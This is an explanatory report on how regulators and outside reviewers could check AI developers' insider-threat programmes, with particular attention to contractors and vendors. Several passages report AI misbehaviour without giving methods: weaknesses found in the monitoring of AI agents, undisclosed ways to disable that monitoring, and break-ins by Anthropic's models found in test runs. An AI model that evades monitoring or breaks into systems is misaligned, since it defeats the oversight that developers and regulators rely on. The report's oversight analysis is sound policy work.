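A developer's claim that its insider-threat programme works is weak evidence, because a developer with a poor programme would say much the same. Suppose half of all developers have good programmes. If 95 percent of those and 85 percent of the others announce that their controls work, an announcement raises the chance that a given programme is good from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If an outside review passes 90 percent of good programmes and 30 percent of bad ones, a pass raises the chance from 50 percent to 75 percent.

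A company can also mislead people by accident. The Next Web reported that, in its first risk report, Anthropic overlooked its human feedback platforms, where the internal setting that turned off the bioweapons filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic could find those conversations only by searching the raw transcripts.

Some details need protection. Anthropic's August report left out the simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents, to keep those methods out of search engines and training data. A programme for human insiders would similarly need to protect its alarm thresholds, the locations of decoy files and the names of people who can approve copying the model weights. Other facts are already known to the people who might exploit them. A rater who has worked on a platform for a month knows whether anyone has ever checked their identity, so hiding that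 from a regulator protects the company's reputation more than its models.

Delaying public disclosure resolves part of the conflict. Anthropic closed the gap on its feedback platforms in April and described it publicly in August, when the description could no longer help anyone get in. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A developer could handle gaps in its insider-threat programme similarly, by telling the regulator at once and the public after 90 days. Replacing a bad vendor may take longer than repairing software, so the regulator would need the power to extend the deadline.

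### A reporting scheme for insiders

Delaney and colleagues designed a reporting scheme in April 2026 with this conflict in mind. Under it, a developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model inside the company is acceptably safe. The developer has to show only that the internal model adds little to the risk already posed by publicly available AI. The evidence on human insiders comes under three headings.

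**Means** covers what an insider could do with the model's help. The developer reports experiments that test whether people using its internal model do better than people using public ones on expert-level tasks related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It also reports the model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised users. If the internal model is no more useful than a public one, a malicious insider gains little from it.

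**Motive** covers whether insiders are likely to want to do harm. Nobody can measure that directly, so the developer describes its background checks for high-risk roles, lists violations of security rules, malicious or not, and explains how it deals with people who cause concern. It also reports how many people it has flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

**Opportunity** covers what the controls would let an insider do. The developer reports its rules for granting access, roughly how many people have each kind of access, its logging, its limits on outgoing data, and which actions need several people's approval. It also reports past breaches and the results of tests that imitate insiders, including insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service.

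Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve. They trust arguments from opportunity most when the developer regularly attacks its own controls. Opportunity also deserves the most weight for insiders, because a spy with a clean record and no violations looks the same as a loyal employee.

The scheme puts the evidence on insiders in a separate annex that goes to the regulator in confidence, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests. The public may read a summary of the evidence on misbehaving models. Developers must report every three months, and within 14 days if something, such as a serious security incident, undermines the previous safety case. Each report must present the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain why any evidence was left out. The rule on omissions could matter a great deal for vendors,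 because a developer that left out vendors' workers would have to give a reason.

Several of the items would help a regulator see whether the programme covers contractors.

| Evidence | Whom Delaney and colleagues mention | What it reveals about contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with each kind of access | Employees and contractors | Who has access, but not whether the controls work on them |
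| Number who can use models with reduced filters | Employees and contractors | Whether outsiders use the most dangerous versions |
| Violations of security rules | Employees and contractors | Little if the figure is zero, since perhaps nobody looked |
| Handling of people who cause concern | Employees or contractors | Whether a procedure for contractors exists |
| Background checks | People in high-risk roles | Something only if the developer states who checks whom |
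| Training against manipulation, and confidential reporting channels | Employees | Nothing |

The counts are the most useful item, but companies can define "contractors" differently. The invented company from the earlier sections has 620 employees, 140 contractors and 100 vendor workers in its Core tier. It could report 140 contractors or 240, depending on whether it includes the vendor workers. A regulator should ask for all three numbers, with evaluators and cloud technicians listed separately.

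The scheme also covers only models that pose more risk than anything the developer has released. The invented company's 17,500 lowest-tier workers write the training data for its next model, but they use released models with the filters on, so its report might not mention them. The scheme does not require the developer to report whether it has checked its vendors' screening, how long leavers' accounts stay open, or whether staged thefts succeed more often from a vendor's account than from an employee's.

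A developer's report will omit any workers the developer has forgotten. In early 2026, a correct answer to the question about reduced filters would have included the roughly 50,000 vendor workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A regulator could catch such an omission by comparing the report with a record made for another purpose. If vendors have billed a developer for the work of 50,000 people and its report lists 2,000 contractors, the regulator can ask about the difference. Making such comparisons takes staff and expertise, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it.

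### What can an outside reviewer add?

An independent reviewer can read what the public can't and publish a judgement on it. METR has done this for several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, though not for the company's controls on human insiders. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is a useful example of the method, although it concerns the danger that Anthropic's own models might act against the company's intentions.

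Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

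A review of an insider-threat programme could easily turn out the same way, since a company will more readily publish a description of its controls than a list of the times they failed. Hands-on testing can find problems that the company has missed and that a reviewer therefore can't find by reading its report. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The equivalent for vendors would be to give the reviewer a rater's account and a list of accounts taken directly from the login system.

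Redactions limit what the public learns even from a thorough review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

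METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reviewer of an insider-threat programme could usefully include a similar statement without revealing any alarm thresholds.

Reviewers can also compare the private version of a company's report with the public one. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was defensible but left out the uncertainty. A claim that "nearly all" people with sensitive access have passed a background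 check could leave out just as much.

METR has had much better access since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The six are insiders whom Anthropic doesn't employ, so its insider-threat programme has to cover them without letting the company control what they find.

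Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case. The objection about authority is harder to answer because, although Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, banks have no power to remove their supervisors.

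### Who can demand the evidence?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In the relevant passage, the laws specifically mention models that get around human oversight, but not malicious staff or contractors. Delaney and colleagues note that developers have wide discretion over what to include. It is also unclear whether a model counts as being used internally when a vendor's rater uses it at home on the vendor's contract, so a developer could probably file a report that never mentions vendors.

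Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. In California, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The vendor workers who used Mythos Preview without permission took no weights and are not known to have hurt anyone, so California would probably not have required a report.

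Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require them. How much the audits reveal about vendors will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a developer whose framework makes no commitments about vendors could pass without any review of how it oversees them. The audit reports should therefore state whether the auditors examined any vendor's records.

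The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers. Developers that sign the code of practice must give it a description of all their security measures, including background checks on contractors who might get access to the weights. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand further information from a developer, evaluate its model and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to ask for a vendor's screening records, but the request would go to the developer, which can hand over only what its contract with the vendor entitles it to see.

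Politicians can ask questions, but a company may not answer them fully. In a follow-up letter about the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions still open, including whether the three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but individual members can't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

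### Which kind of oversight would find a failure at a vendor?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes four ways to improve security at AI developers. It draws on interviews and on seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rates each option on the security it would achieve, how likely companies are to comply, and the burden on industry. The relevant test here is instead whether an option could detect a programme that works for staff but fails for vendors.

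| Option | How outsiders would check | Could they find a failure at a vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Government standard | Inspections, audits, penetration tests by the government, quarterly reports and protected whistleblowers | Yes, if inspectors can examine vendors' records and test vendor accounts |
| Authorisation for federal use | Audits by an outside assessor, regular scans for software flaws, and incident reports | Only on the systems that the authorisation covers |
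| Industry certification | Much the same checks, under rules that the industry sets | Yes, if the members agree to include vendors |
| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory checks | Only if the developer looks for it |

Of the options, only a government standard could expose a developer that doesn't want to be checked. It would apply to every developer of high-risk models, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. Government testers could start from a rater's account, and a rater could report a shared password without relying on the developer's goodwill. But the standard would need a new law from Congress, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to impose the highest costs. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The Department of Energy has far more power over the contractors at its nuclear weapons sites than any AI regulator has over a data vendor,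 but it still couldn't confirm that all the contractors' cleared workers had been trained.

The US government could extend FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, to AI developers. FedRAMP's strictest level already includes NIST's rules on outside personnel. But an assessor examines only the system that the government will use, so a platform where freelancers rate answers for the next model could fall outside the assessment. Scans for software flaws also wouldn't show that a vendor had never screened its workers. A developer that finds the rules too strict can avoid them by giving up its federal customers.

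Industry certification scores poorly in the RAND study because joining is voluntary and companies might agree on lenient rules. It may work better for vendors than those ratings suggest. Several developers often use the same vendor, so one audit of a company like Mercor could serve all of them, and a vendor would struggle to refuse an audit that its largest customers requested together. The developers' consortium should choose and pay the auditors, because the accusations against Delve show what customers fear when a company pays for its own certification.

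Self-regulation is the least expensive option, but it also reveals the least. The government could still offer developers penetration tests and help with vetting, and a conscientious developer might use them to test its vendors. The public would learn the results only if the developer chose to publish them.

Under any of these arrangements, an auditor's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on which files the auditor opens. The invented company has 950 people in its two most sensitive tiers, of whom 100 are vendor workers. Suppose that 30 of those 100 never had a background check and everyone else did. An auditor who picks 25 files at random from all 950 has about a 44 percent chance of missing all 30. If the auditor picks the 25 at random from the vendor workers alone, that chance falls to less than one in 30,000.
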